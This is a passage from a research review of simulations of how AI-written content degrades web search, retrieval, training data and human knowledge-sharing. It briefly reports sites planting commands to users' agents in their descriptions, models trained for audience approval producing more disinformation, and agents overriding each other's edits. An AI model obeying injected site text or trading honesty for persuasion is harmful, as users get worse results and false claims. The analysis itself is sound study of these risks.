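1. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the pages for each query five times, reading them in a different order each time, and the researchers averaged the ranks.
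2. A logistic regression, which estimates how likely a page is to be a winner, compared the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features such as length, headings and quotations. The five features that best separated the two groups became the targets, set at the winners' average values.
3. Each losing page had about a 29% chance of a rewrite. GPT-5.4-mini moved its features towards the targets, with instructions to keep the facts and invent nothing.
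4. At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each page from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Rank is a reasonable stand-in for citations here. When Gemini wrote answers from the same pages, a page it cited had outranked a page it didn't cite about 85% of the time.

Losing pages move towards the winners' profile because the simulation makes them, so that movement isn't a finding. Gao and colleagues asked whether the pages closest to the profile were also the better ones. They measured this with Spearman's *ρ*, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated:

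*ρ* = Spearman(closeness to the winning profile, judged quality)

| Domain | *ρ* at start | *ρ* after 5 rounds | *ρ* after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.008 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web questions | 0.202 | 0.110 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
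| News | 0.164 | 0.108 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The link between winning features and quality weakened in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. Average quality hardly changed in News and Debate, rose in Retail, and fell most in Books.

The link between a page's features and its quality can weaken without the pages getting worse, which is an example of Goodhart's law across a whole collection of pages. Suppose good product pages tend to have clear headings and weak ones don't. If the owners of weak pages add headings, those pages may be no less useful than before, but headings no longer help anyone tell good pages from weak ones.

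Even before anyone rewrote a page, though, the link was weak, averaging only 0.12, so the winning features were a poor guide to quality. Most of the decline came in the first five rounds, and it wasn't steady. In News, *ρ* was 0.191 after 15 rounds, higher than at the start. Each domain has at most 200 pages, so a change in one domain could easily be chance. The decline in all six is better evidence, because it would happen only one time in 64 if rises and falls were equally likely.

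### Was it the copying or just the rewriting?

Gao and colleagues ran the same process in three domains with randomly chosen targets to check whether twenty rounds of rewriting by a language model would make pages more similar regardless of the target.

| Domain | Change in *ρ*, copying winners | Change in *ρ*, random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
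| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Copying winners weakened the link more than random rewriting did in each domain. The Debate comparison provides almost no evidence, though, because the random-target run started with a *ρ* of 0.009, leaving almost no link to weaken. In News, random rewriting produced about a third of the decline that copying winners did. The control supports the explanation, mainly because of the Retail and News results, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect comes from competition.

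The pages in CHASE barely became more alike, even though its full name includes "Content Homogenization". On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, average similarity rose by no more than 0.014 in five domains and fell slightly in Retail. Herding was clearer among students in ranking contests, who could borrow a winner's content. The publishers in CHASE copied features such as length but had to keep their own facts.

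Another model checked 3,472 rewrites and found invented material in 3.4%. A page that never wins goes through nearly six rewrites in 20 rounds, so if the errors are independent, almost a fifth of such pages would pick up at least one invention. The check compared each rewrite only with the version just before it, so it would not have flagged inventions carried over from earlier rounds.

Three people rated 60 of the pages, and their scores agreed moderately well with the judge model's (a correlation of 0.58). The simulated publishers are less realistic than the judge, because each learns exactly which features won, which no real publisher can do, and none tries to anticipate its rivals.

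### A market that settles at a worse level

Publishers know much less in WildRegistry, the simulated market of 100 websites built by Guo and colleagues. It replays 9,771 real search requests in the order people made them, and the 60-day results cover 4,675 of these. Each day works as follows:

1. For each request, a user's agent reads a short description of every site and chooses a few to ask.
2. The chosen sites' own agents search their documents and return what they find.
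3. Another agent selects from this material and produces a ranked list of citations.
4. At the end of the day, ten of the sites may revise their descriptions. Each sees only the requests that reached it and whether its documents earned a citation.

A revision to a site's description adds up to eight terms from the site's own records to a sentence that invites the user's agent to "also consider this site" for those subjects. Academia.edu, for example, began advertising itself for "research" and "sustainability". The documents never change, the other 90 sites keep their original descriptions, and DeepSeek V4-Flash plays every role.

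Guo and colleagues also traced the source of the 1.25-point loss in selection quality that accompanied the ten sites' 48.6% gain in exposure. The ten contributed 0.72 points more than before, and the other 90 contributed 1.97 points less. Most of the loss came from requests for which none of the ten had anything relevant. On those requests, a rewritten description could only take a place from a better site, and quality fell by 2.66 points. When at least one of the ten had something relevant, their gain almost offset the other sites' loss.

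Later steps repaired part of the damage, since an agent can ignore useless documents once it has seen them. The quality of the documents the agent finally cited fell by only 0.47 points.

The market stayed at this lower level because no participant had both the information and the motive to raise it. Suppose a new term gets a site chosen for ten more requests and cited in four of them. On the other six, the site takes a place that a better site could have filled. Its records include the four new citations but not what users missed on the other six requests, so it keeps the term. The user's agent could learn from those six failures, but in the basic version it has no memory and reads only the descriptions.

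Over the first third of the run, the average adapting site changed its terms on about 39% of days. Over the last 20 days it did so on 2.5%. Guo and colleagues call this an approximate rewriting equilibrium, which they define by two conditions over those 20 days:

- the average daily change, measured as 1 − (terms in common / all terms used on either day), is at most 0.02
- sites change their terms on at most 5% of site-days

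The first figure was 0.015, so the market met both conditions, but these only require the descriptions to stop changing. Guo and colleagues did not test whether a site could still gain by acting differently, so this may not be an equilibrium in the usual sense. In a separate trial, the ten sites put commands to the user's agent in their descriptions. They got 2.38 times the exposure that ordinary rewriting had earned, and selection quality dropped by another 6 points. The stable point therefore depends on sites using only the moves the simulation allows.

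The size of the loss isn't stable either. Selection quality fell by 0.40 and 1.15 points in two repeats of the 60-day run, and by 2.23 in a version without the eight-term limit. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B played every role, rewriting did not lower selection quality. In a shorter 30-day version, two different groups of ten adapting sites lowered quality by 1.60 and 1.98 points, while a group of thirty lowered it by 2.46, so tripling the number of adapting sites increased the loss by much less than a factor of three.

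### Paying sites for past delivery

Guo and colleagues then gave the market a memory. Their rule, Delivery-Evidence Credit, has two parts. Credit looks for earlier, comparable requests on which a site's documents earned a citation, and attaches one such example to the site's description before the user's agent chooses. Withhold removes a site from the current choice if all of these are true:

- the site has changed its description
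- the user's agent has chosen it at least twice for comparable requests
- none of those requests led to a citation of its documents

For one request, about the history of golf tourism in Spain, Academia.edu had been selected because of its rewritten description, even though its documents had repeatedly gone unused on similar requests. Withhold replaced it with the Guardian, which had supplied a cited document for a similar question. The score for that request rose from 75.7 to 81.9.

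| 60-day run | Selection quality | Quality of cited documents | Exposure of the ten sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed descriptions | 51.91 | 41.32 | 5.11 |
| Rewriting | 50.66 | 40.85 | 7.60 |
| Rewriting, with Withhold | 50.87 | 41.12 | 7.14 |
| Rewriting, with Credit | 52.06 | 41.20 | 6.36 |
| Rewriting, with both | 52.80 | 41.56 | 7.34 |

With both parts, users did better than before anyone rewrote a description, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their gain. Withhold does little alone because it can empty a place, but Credit is needed to identify who should fill it.

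To put users and sites on one scale, Guo and colleagues priced exposure at the rate the market had paid for it in lost quality:

*λ* = (51.91 − 50.66) / (7.60 − 5.11) ≈ 0.50

Compared with uncontrolled rewriting, the full rule is then worth

(52.80 − 50.66) + 0.50 × (7.34 − 7.60) ≈ 2.01 points

The price is debatable, but it doesn't matter for the comparison with fixed descriptions, because both quality and exposure are higher under the rule.

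The rule also changed what sites wrote. By the end of the run, the share of claims not backed by past delivery was 43.8% lower than under uncontrolled rewriting. To test whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues gave the user's agent only the descriptions, without Credit or Withhold. Its choices were 2.47 points better with the descriptions written under the rule. A site learns from the requests it receives, so when the rule sends it more requests it can answer, it also learns to advertise those subjects.

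A general reputation score did not have this effect. In the 30-day version, ranking sites by how often their documents had earned citations overall cut selection quality from 51.0 to 42.0. A site's average record is a poor guide to how well it covers a specific topic, such as how fjords form.

Part of the 0.89-point improvement over fixed descriptions may come from having a memory, which the market with fixed descriptions lacked. Guo and colleagues did not report a run that combined fixed descriptions with Credit, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from healthier competition.

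A citation is also only a proxy for usefulness, and publishers can pursue citations directly. When the ten sites could rewrite their documents as well as their descriptions, the rule raised selection quality from 50.9 to 52.0, still below the 52.6 for the same period without any rewriting. New sites would also have no past deliveries for Credit to show. The simulation didn't test this problem, since all 100 sites were present from the first day.

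### Training a model to win an audience

In WildRegistry the sites' text changes while the models stay the same. El and Zou instead trained the models, but in a single pass rather than over many rounds. For each product, political candidate or news article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people who each chose the message they preferred, and the model was trained on the majority's choice. The training and test sets each had 1,024 items per task.

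The table gives results for the training method that also taught the model to predict what the audience thought. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. Harmful content means misrepresentation in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task | Model | Wins against its untrained version | Harmful content before | Harmful content after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
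| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Small gains in appeal usually came with more harmful content, but El and Zou's summary pairs the figures misleadingly. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales increase raised deceptive marketing by 5.7%. For elections, the summary pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

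Some of the rises are also very small in absolute terms. Qwen's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 in 1,024 while its sales hardly improved, which is weak evidence of a trade-off between winning and honesty.

"Disinformation" here means any number or quantitative claim that GPT-4o flagged as missing from the source. In one case, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. This test misses false claims without numbers and would count a correct figure as disinformation if it wasn't in the source.

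### Can simulated audiences stand in for people?

To check one result with people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of sales pitches for 49 products. Llama wrote one pitch in each pair before training and the other after. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The statistical test somewhat overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, even though each person made about 24 of them.

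The participants never saw the products, so they could not discover that a phone case wasn't silicone, return it or leave a bad review. Their choices support the simulation as a guide to first impressions in one sales task, but provide no evidence about voters or social media users, or about how an audience reacts after it discovers a false claim.

The findings on harm depend more on the audience than the finding that trained models win more often. El and Zou's first simulated audience was made up of short character sketches, some of them of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. A second version instead described each person by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models still won more often, but harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons, down from 18 of 20 with the first audience. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation shrank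 from 188.6% to 77.4%. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections rose with both audiences, so those results are safer to rely on.

Simulated people can also behave plausibly as individuals but unrealistically as a group. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, where agents crowded onto one road after a warning, 129 of 240 human participants averaged less than 60 minutes per trip, while none of the agents did. Ezaki and colleagues attribute this to the agents' shared model, which made them react alike, while people's varied reactions spread them between the roads, but the experiment's design did not isolate that cause.

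The same problem could affect the publishing simulations. One model wrote every page revision in CHASE, and one model ran all the sites in WildRegistry. Publishers with different tools and ideas might diverge more. But if most publishers use the same few models, the simulations could be closer to reality than a contest between people would be.

Simulating readers with language models is also easier to justify when the real readers are language models, such as shopping agents that choose between product pages. WildRegistry depicts a web in which agents choose sites for their users, so its results should transfer better to AI agents than to people. However, the contrast between DeepSeek and Qwen suggests that the choice of model still matters.

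### When separate agents must share one object

Paliskara and colleagues compared separate agents with a single shared one, but the agents in their experiment did not adapt between runs. Two of the experiment's four settings, the computing budget and the clinic's calendar, are mostly about dividing a scarce resource. The other two look more like shared information spaces.

In one simulation, 4, 8 or 16 people each sent an agent to put together a group food order or a booking. As on a wiki page, any agent could edit the shared version, and only one version could stand. One user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A single agent serving everyone honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents that could message one another.

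The separate agents failed mostly because they acted before they had read everything. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that finalised the order, but that agent had received it before acting in only 47% to 67% of completed runs. The request survived in 56% to 68% of cases when the agent had received it in time, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. In most runs, at least one agent also made an edit that went against the request, but Paliskara and colleagues could not show that these edits caused the poor results.

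They reran the failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns kept the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the block. Written rules against overriding other agents' edits helped, but the overrides continued.

The other setting is a merge queue, where developers' changes wait to enter a shared program. Four users each want a fix accepted before a deadline, but there are too few test machines to check them all, a shortage of checking capacity like the one in curl's queue of security reports. Teams of separate agents using Opus 5 achieved 81% of the value of the best possible plan, while a single agent achieved 92%. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 93%. The teams rarely put the most valuable changes first. When the Opus 5 agents learned the release manager's order of priority, they did better than the single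 agent. Paliskara and colleagues built only three versions of this setting, so the percentages could change with others.

The agents in the clinic could read and write shared patient notes. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time when these notes and the calendar were their only means of communication, and 70% when they could also send direct messages. Agents may coordinate better through a well-kept shared record than through conversation. The open web has no equivalent of the single agent, because no one could appoint one agent to act for every publisher.

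### Comparing the effects

The four simulations measure different things, so their results don't convert into a common unit. Their rough sizes are still informative.

| Simulation | Change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| CHASE | Average page quality, scale of 1 to 5 | −0.03 |
| WildRegistry | Selection quality, scale of 0 to 100 | −1.25 |
| El and Zou | Share of messages with disinformation or misrepresentation | −2.3 to +3.1 percentage points |
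| Paliskara and colleagues, merge queue | Share of the best achievable value | −11 and −15 percentage points |

The largest loss comes from the experiment in which agents didn't adapt. One reason may be that good pages in a ranking remain available alongside the bad ones, and the ranker reads them all. A premature checkout, by contrast, decides the result for everyone. A wiki falls between these cases, since it shows one version at a time but lets editors restore an earlier one.

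The losses in CHASE and WildRegistry may also be small because both simulations keep the number of competitors fixed. In the forum example, nearly all the damage came from new posts. An operator might be able to create a thousand sites as easily as one, but the ten sites in WildRegistry could not add more. These simulations therefore probably understate the damage wherever adding pages is easy.

The ranking model in CHASE never changes either. A search company would notice that its favoured features had stopped predicting quality, and would retrain its ranker or add new signals. That could make the ranker's features predict quality again, or it could give publishers a new profile to copy, as happened when review spam returned after each search engine update. Delivery-Evidence Credit is closer to a ranker that learns, because its records grow every day, but its rules stay the same.

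Finally, readers cannot leave in any of the simulations. WildRegistry replays the same requests even if earlier results were poor, so its publishers never lose their audience. If readers could leave, every site would lose exposure, including the sites that drove them away. But the ten adapting sites raised their exposure by 48.6%, so requests would have to fall by about a third before those sites were worse off than at the start, while the other 90 would lose readers as soon as anyone left.

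## Does polluted content weaken the systems that search and learn from it?

AI output can affect later AI systems as well as readers, because it changes the material those systems search and learn from. This feedback can happen in three ways: search engines retrieve AI-written pages, developers train new models on them, and people who get good answers from AI may stop writing pages of their own. The evidence on retrieval comes from laboratory tests, the evidence on training from proofs and small training experiments, and the evidence on human contribution from an economic model and data from real forums.

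### When search engines retrieve AI-written pages

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, used Google to find ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions with known answers. They then had GPT-5-nano, a cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, write 20 more pages per question by combining some of the originals into search-optimised articles. They added one of these pages per question in each round, so after 20 rounds AI had written two-thirds of the pages.

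In each round, a ranker picked ten pages and GPT-5-nano answered the question from them. One ranker was BM25, an older method that matches words, and the other was GPT-5-nano itself.

| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, GPT-5-nano | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
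| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

Both rankers gave AI pages more than their share of the top places, but the answers stayed about as accurate. One reason is that 67% of the AI pages included the right answer, compared with 52% of the originals. A page that merges several sources is more likely to include it.

Pages can also be just as accurate on average while giving a reader fewer independent sources to compare. Suppose each of ten pages has a 70% chance of being right. If the pages are independent, all ten will be wrong about six times in a million. If nine of them copy the tenth, all ten will be wrong 30% of the time, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake.

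Yu and colleagues describe their result as a severe collapse in source diversity, but they measured only who wrote the pages, not how many different facts or views the pages contained. Content diversity probably fell too, since all the AI pages drew on the same ten originals, but we can't tell by how much. The originals also stayed available throughout. On the real web, the loss could be greater if publishers who lose their readers stop writing.

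In a second test, GPT-5-nano wrote fluent pages with false names and numbers. When these were two-thirds of all pages, they made up 19% of BM25's top ten results and less than 0.1% of the other ranker's. Yu and colleagues call BM25's result a critical vulnerability, although choosing pages at random would have given 67%. The answering model cited almost none of the false pages, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2% to 65.6%. These systems were much better at rejecting bad AI pages than at keeping a mix of sources when the AI pages were good.

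### Do search engines favour AI text?

Many modern search systems use neural retrievers, which compare the meaning of a query and a passage instead of matching words. Studies from 2024 found that these retrievers ranked AI rewrites above human passages with the same meaning, a tendency called source bias. Newer work confirms the bias in many retrievers but disputes that it is built into the technology.

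Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries matched with relevant passages. They scored how well each retriever ranked the human and AI versions of the right passage, and expressed the gap as a percentage of the average score. Before training, the retriever Contriever favoured human text by 19.9% on one dataset and 17.7% on another. Afterwards, it favoured AI text by 25.5% and 22.6%. Before training, other retrievers each favoured human text on one dataset and AI text on the other.

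*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on all 14 datasets. The average effect was modest, with AI passages taking about 55% of the top five places after weighting higher places more heavily. General-purpose retrievers gave mixed results, and some clearly favoured human text.

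Huang and colleagues trace the bias to the training examples. Passages that people had marked as relevant were more fluent and predictable than the rest, so a retriever could learn to treat that style, which AI text tends to share, as a sign of relevance. Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because its correlation with the retrievers' scores was very weak, at most 0.033 in either direction. Xion and Nejdl also found little support for it. Search companies could reduce a bias that comes from training data. These were laboratory tests of public retrievers, and commercial search engines combine many other signals.

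### Answers made from earlier answers

A model may also retrieve pages that someone produced from its own earlier answers. Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* simulated this with 1,019 questions that have no single right answer, such as who the best streamers on Twitch are. Graphite sells optimisation advice, so it benefits from interest in the subject, but it has published its raw data.

The most realistic version works like this:

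1. A model answers a question ten times, using web pages that ChatGPT had cited for it.
2. The model turns one of the answers into an article, which joins the collection of pages.
3. A search tool picks the ten most relevant passages from the collection, and the model answers again.
4. The cycle runs for up to 30 rounds.

For questions that compare named things, Graphite counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same ones. For other questions, every sampled pair of answers had to be paraphrases. Of 1,528 simulations, 79.6% ended in collapse. These simulations included less realistic versions, in which AI articles replaced the original pages, and some questions whose answers already agreed at the start. In the largest run of the realistic version, with 742 questions, the share of questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%. Answers did not collapse in control runs without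 the new articles.

Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with different lists, so chance largely decided which streamers remained on them. The convergence therefore doesn't show that the model was settling on better answers.

AI authorship alone doesn't explain the collapse. In one experiment, AI had written at least part of about 40% of the original pages, yet only 3% of the questions had collapsed before the new articles were added. The model cited 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers, compared with 9.4% of other AI pages and 7.4% of human ones. After Graphite adjusted for differences in quality, the model was still 26 percentage points more likely to cite an article based on its own answer. The same preference may have inflated Yu and colleagues' results, because one model wrote the pages, answered the questions and, in half the tests, ranked the pages.

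The danger on the live web therefore depends on how often a model retrieves an article based on its own answer to much the same question. Graphite could not identify such articles among real pages. It found that the share of pages cited by ChatGPT that contained AI text rose from 38.9% in January 2026 to 42.7% in June, but most of these pages may be the relatively harmless kind. The simulation also leaves out new human-written pages, which would probably slow the collapse. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* cautions that the study does not prove real AI search is collapsing.

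### What happens when models train on AI text?

Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality and variety when each generation of models trains on text generated by earlier ones. It can happen even if every model learns perfectly, because a limited sample of text leaves things out.

Suppose 12 web pages give six explanations of an event, with two pages for each. A model learns these proportions and writes 12 new pages, choosing an explanation at random each time. The chance that it never chooses a particular explanation is (5/6)¹², or about 11%. If the next model trains only on the new pages, any explanation missing from them is permanently lost.

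Let *D* be the chance that two pages by the same model give different explanations. If each generation writes *n* pages and the next trains only on those, the average *D* after *t* generations is

*D*ₜ = *D*₀ (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ

If developers instead keep the original pages and everything written since, each new batch is a smaller part of the total:

*D*ₜ = *D*ₜ₋₁ (1 − 1/(*n*(*t* + 1)²))

| Generation | *D*, training only on the latest pages | *D*, training on all pages so far |
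|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

When models are given only the latest pages, a single explanation eventually takes over. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes the same outcome for language models trained entirely on synthetic text. Most of the variety in explanations survives if developers keep all the pages.

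The example leaves out other sources of error. Real models learn imperfectly, and Xie and Hu point out that settings that favour the most likely wording remove rare material faster than random choice would.

### Why researchers disagree about model collapse

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable in a simple statistical model if synthetic data completely replaces real data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a seemingly conflicting result that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

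Both results can hold because they compare a model with different baselines. Real data may stop each generation from being worse than the last, while the synthetic data still leaves a model worse than one trained on the same amount of human text. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the second, stricter baseline. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, and argued that the popular account had become oversimplified.

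AI text is unlikely to replace human text on the web completely. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), people still write about half of new online articles, a share that has hardly changed since early 2025. Developers can also keep archives from before ChatGPT. But old archives contain nothing about new events or software, so developers also need recent human text, which is hard to identify. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the known remedies assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text, or has labels for it. A developer who collects pages from the open web may have none of these.

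This evidence comes from proofs and from laboratory experiments in which researchers choose the training data. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), the experiment that made the idea of model collapse famous used OPT-125m, a very small model by current standards. These results don't show that web pages have caused a commercial model to collapse. If they did, the harm would fall on whoever trained or used the model, not on the operators who published the pages.

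### When good advice discourages learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model of how the supply of human knowledge could shrink even if every AI-written page were correct.

To fix a broken database, a programmer needs general knowledge of how databases work and specific knowledge of what is wrong with this one. Working on the problem produces some of both, and the general knowledge can help other people if the programmer shares it. The programmer gains almost nothing from sharing, so this benefit is a positive externality. When an AI agent diagnoses the database, the programmer has much less reason to do that work, and other people lose what they would have learned from it.

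The main variables are:

- *X*, the community's stock of general knowledge, measured by how precise its estimates are
- *e*, each person's learning effort, which costs *e*^α/α
- *τ*, the precision of the AI's advice about a person's own problem
- *I*, the number of people who pool what they learn
- Σ², the speed at which general knowledge goes out of date

If each unit of effort adds *λ* to the pool, the stock changes as follows:

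1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = Σ² + 1/(*X*ₜ + *λIe*ₜ)

People choose the amount of effort that benefits them most. To succeed, they must get both the general and the specific part right, so effort helps more when *X* is high. It helps less when *τ* is high, because the AI has already supplied much of the specific part.

The stock can collapse if people respond strongly enough to incentives, which here means an elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), above 4. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. When *X* is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to *X*². The reward for effort is proportional to √*X*, so people supply effort proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as *X* shrinks, people's effort falls faster than the effort needed to maintain the stock.

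In that case, a community with little general knowledge loses what it has. A community with a lot can keep it as long as the AI's precision stays below a threshold. Above that threshold, every community's general knowledge shrinks towards zero.

The table gives the long-run chance that someone gets the general part right in a community that starts with a large stock. The elasticity is 5, Σ² is 0.1, the precision of people's prior knowledge of their problem is 1, and the model's other constants are 1.

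| AI precision (*τ*) | 2,000 people pool knowledge | 4,000 people pool knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 86% |

Doubling the pool raises the threshold from about 0.18 to 0.34. Pooling helps because each person's effort informs more people, and the larger stock then makes everyone's effort more worthwhile.

An elasticity above 4 is a demanding condition, since at 5, halving the reward for effort would cut effort by 97%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real figure, which probably varies between fields. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) suggests that learning is less responsive in professions with mandatory training. With an elasticity below 4, better AI advice still reduces general knowledge but never eliminates it.

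The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge. This assumption fits poorly in areas such as mathematics, where a computer can check an AI's proof. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add general knowledge, the stock of it no longer fell to zero, though more precise advice still lowered it. If AI also made people much better at pooling what they know, that could outweigh the loss of effort.

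### Stack Overflow and Reddit

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is the best-known real case. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives monthly question counts from the site's public database, which leaves out deleted ones.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
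| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Questions on Stack Overflow had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates a faster decline to June 2020 and contrasts ChatGPT's politeness with the site's moderators, so an unwelcoming atmosphere may have driven some people away. But the earlier fall took more than eight years, and 99% of the remaining questions then disappeared in less than four. Over much of that time, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the company's own surveys, reported in *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

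Reddit did not show a similar decline. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, and the uncertainty range excludes a relative fall of more than 3.4%. AI-written posts do not seem to have hidden a large decline in human-written posts, since their share rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities.

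They also repeated the comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT's release. Communities devoted to casual curiosity lost 18% of their posts after the release, but they had been shrinking at about that rate for years, so the loss may not be an effect of AI. This is a reason to be careful with the most cited estimate for Stack Overflow, a 25% fall within six months of ChatGPT's release. That study compared the site with other websites, so its estimate could include the effects of problems that only Stack Overflow had. Another study they cite found no decline in Reddit's developer communities, which also suggests that the subject alone doesn't explain Stack Overflow's fall. However, the main Reddit comparison ends in May 2023, when far fewer people used AI. A longer comparison found more posts in 2024–25, but Google's dealings with Reddit had changed by then and may have brought in more visitors.

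The kinds of questions that disappeared from Stack Overflow are stronger evidence that AI played a part. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, classified a sample of questions about the programming language Python. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about 33% of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Basic questions declined most on subjects the site had already covered heavily, where AI models had the most text to learn from. Han and colleagues found no similar shift between subjects from 2019 to 2022.

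They conclude that complex knowledge persists, but their figures are shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the Python shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions also fell, from about 16,000 a month in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025.

Reports disagree about who is leaving online communities. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors found that high-reputation users began withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Earlier research summarised in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the decline was concentrated among newer users, while experienced users stayed active. Newcomers may have left first and experts later, once there were fewer questions to answer.

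Stack Overflow replies that its critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge" (quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow*, 2026). The old answers are still there, and many of the missing questions would have repeated them. But software changes, and a programmer who solves a new problem in a private chat with an AI leaves no public answer for the next person. We can't tell from question counts how many of the missing posts would have contained something new.

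## Which rules and designs limit the damage?

A remedy can make posting harder or more expensive, hold operators responsible for what their agents do, block bad material before people read it, or change what operators can earn from it. Large sites usually combine several of these.

### Charging for each post

A fee lowers the level at which spam settles in the forum example. If software makes a post for $0.0001 and the forum charges 1 cent, the total settles at 1,980 posts instead of 200,000. Spam stops altogether when a post costs at least

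*vR*/*U*

which is roughly what the first spam post would earn. With reads worth $20 a day to spammers and 500 useful posts, this comes to 4 cents. Someone who posts once a week would pay about $2 a year. A spammer who tried to keep making 199,500 posts a day would owe $7,980 a day for reads worth at most $20. The forum also doesn't have to decide which posts are spam.

Useful authors have to pay the fee too. At 4 cents each, their 500 posts cost them $20 a day in total, exactly what the audience was worth to spammers. If a read were worth $2 because the spam led to investment scams, the fee would have to be $4 a post. Most useful authors earn nothing from posting, so many would leave, and if half of them did, the necessary fee would double.

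*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes requiring people to wait for each extra submission, with a check on who is waiting. Hiring employees to share the waits saves calendar time but not wages, because each submission still needs its own wait. But if a submission is worth 10,000 and an employee costs 30 an hour, only a wait of more than 333 hours would deter it. Short waits deter people who make a little from each of many posts, but do almost nothing to deter someone who makes a lot from one.

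Some of the best field experience with fees comes from blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026) models automated traders who flood a ledger with speculative transactions, and finds that a high enough minimum fee caps their volume and leaves room for other users. Several blockchains have adopted minimum fees, some in response to spam. Their adoption shows that the fees are practical, but not how much spam they prevented. Fees fail against people who want to cause disruption rather than make money. *StarveSpam* (2025) cites a 2015 campaign whose backers spent hundreds of bitcoins to degrade the Bitcoin network, and warns that well-funded attackers can price out honest users at busy times.

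### Deposits, puzzles and limits

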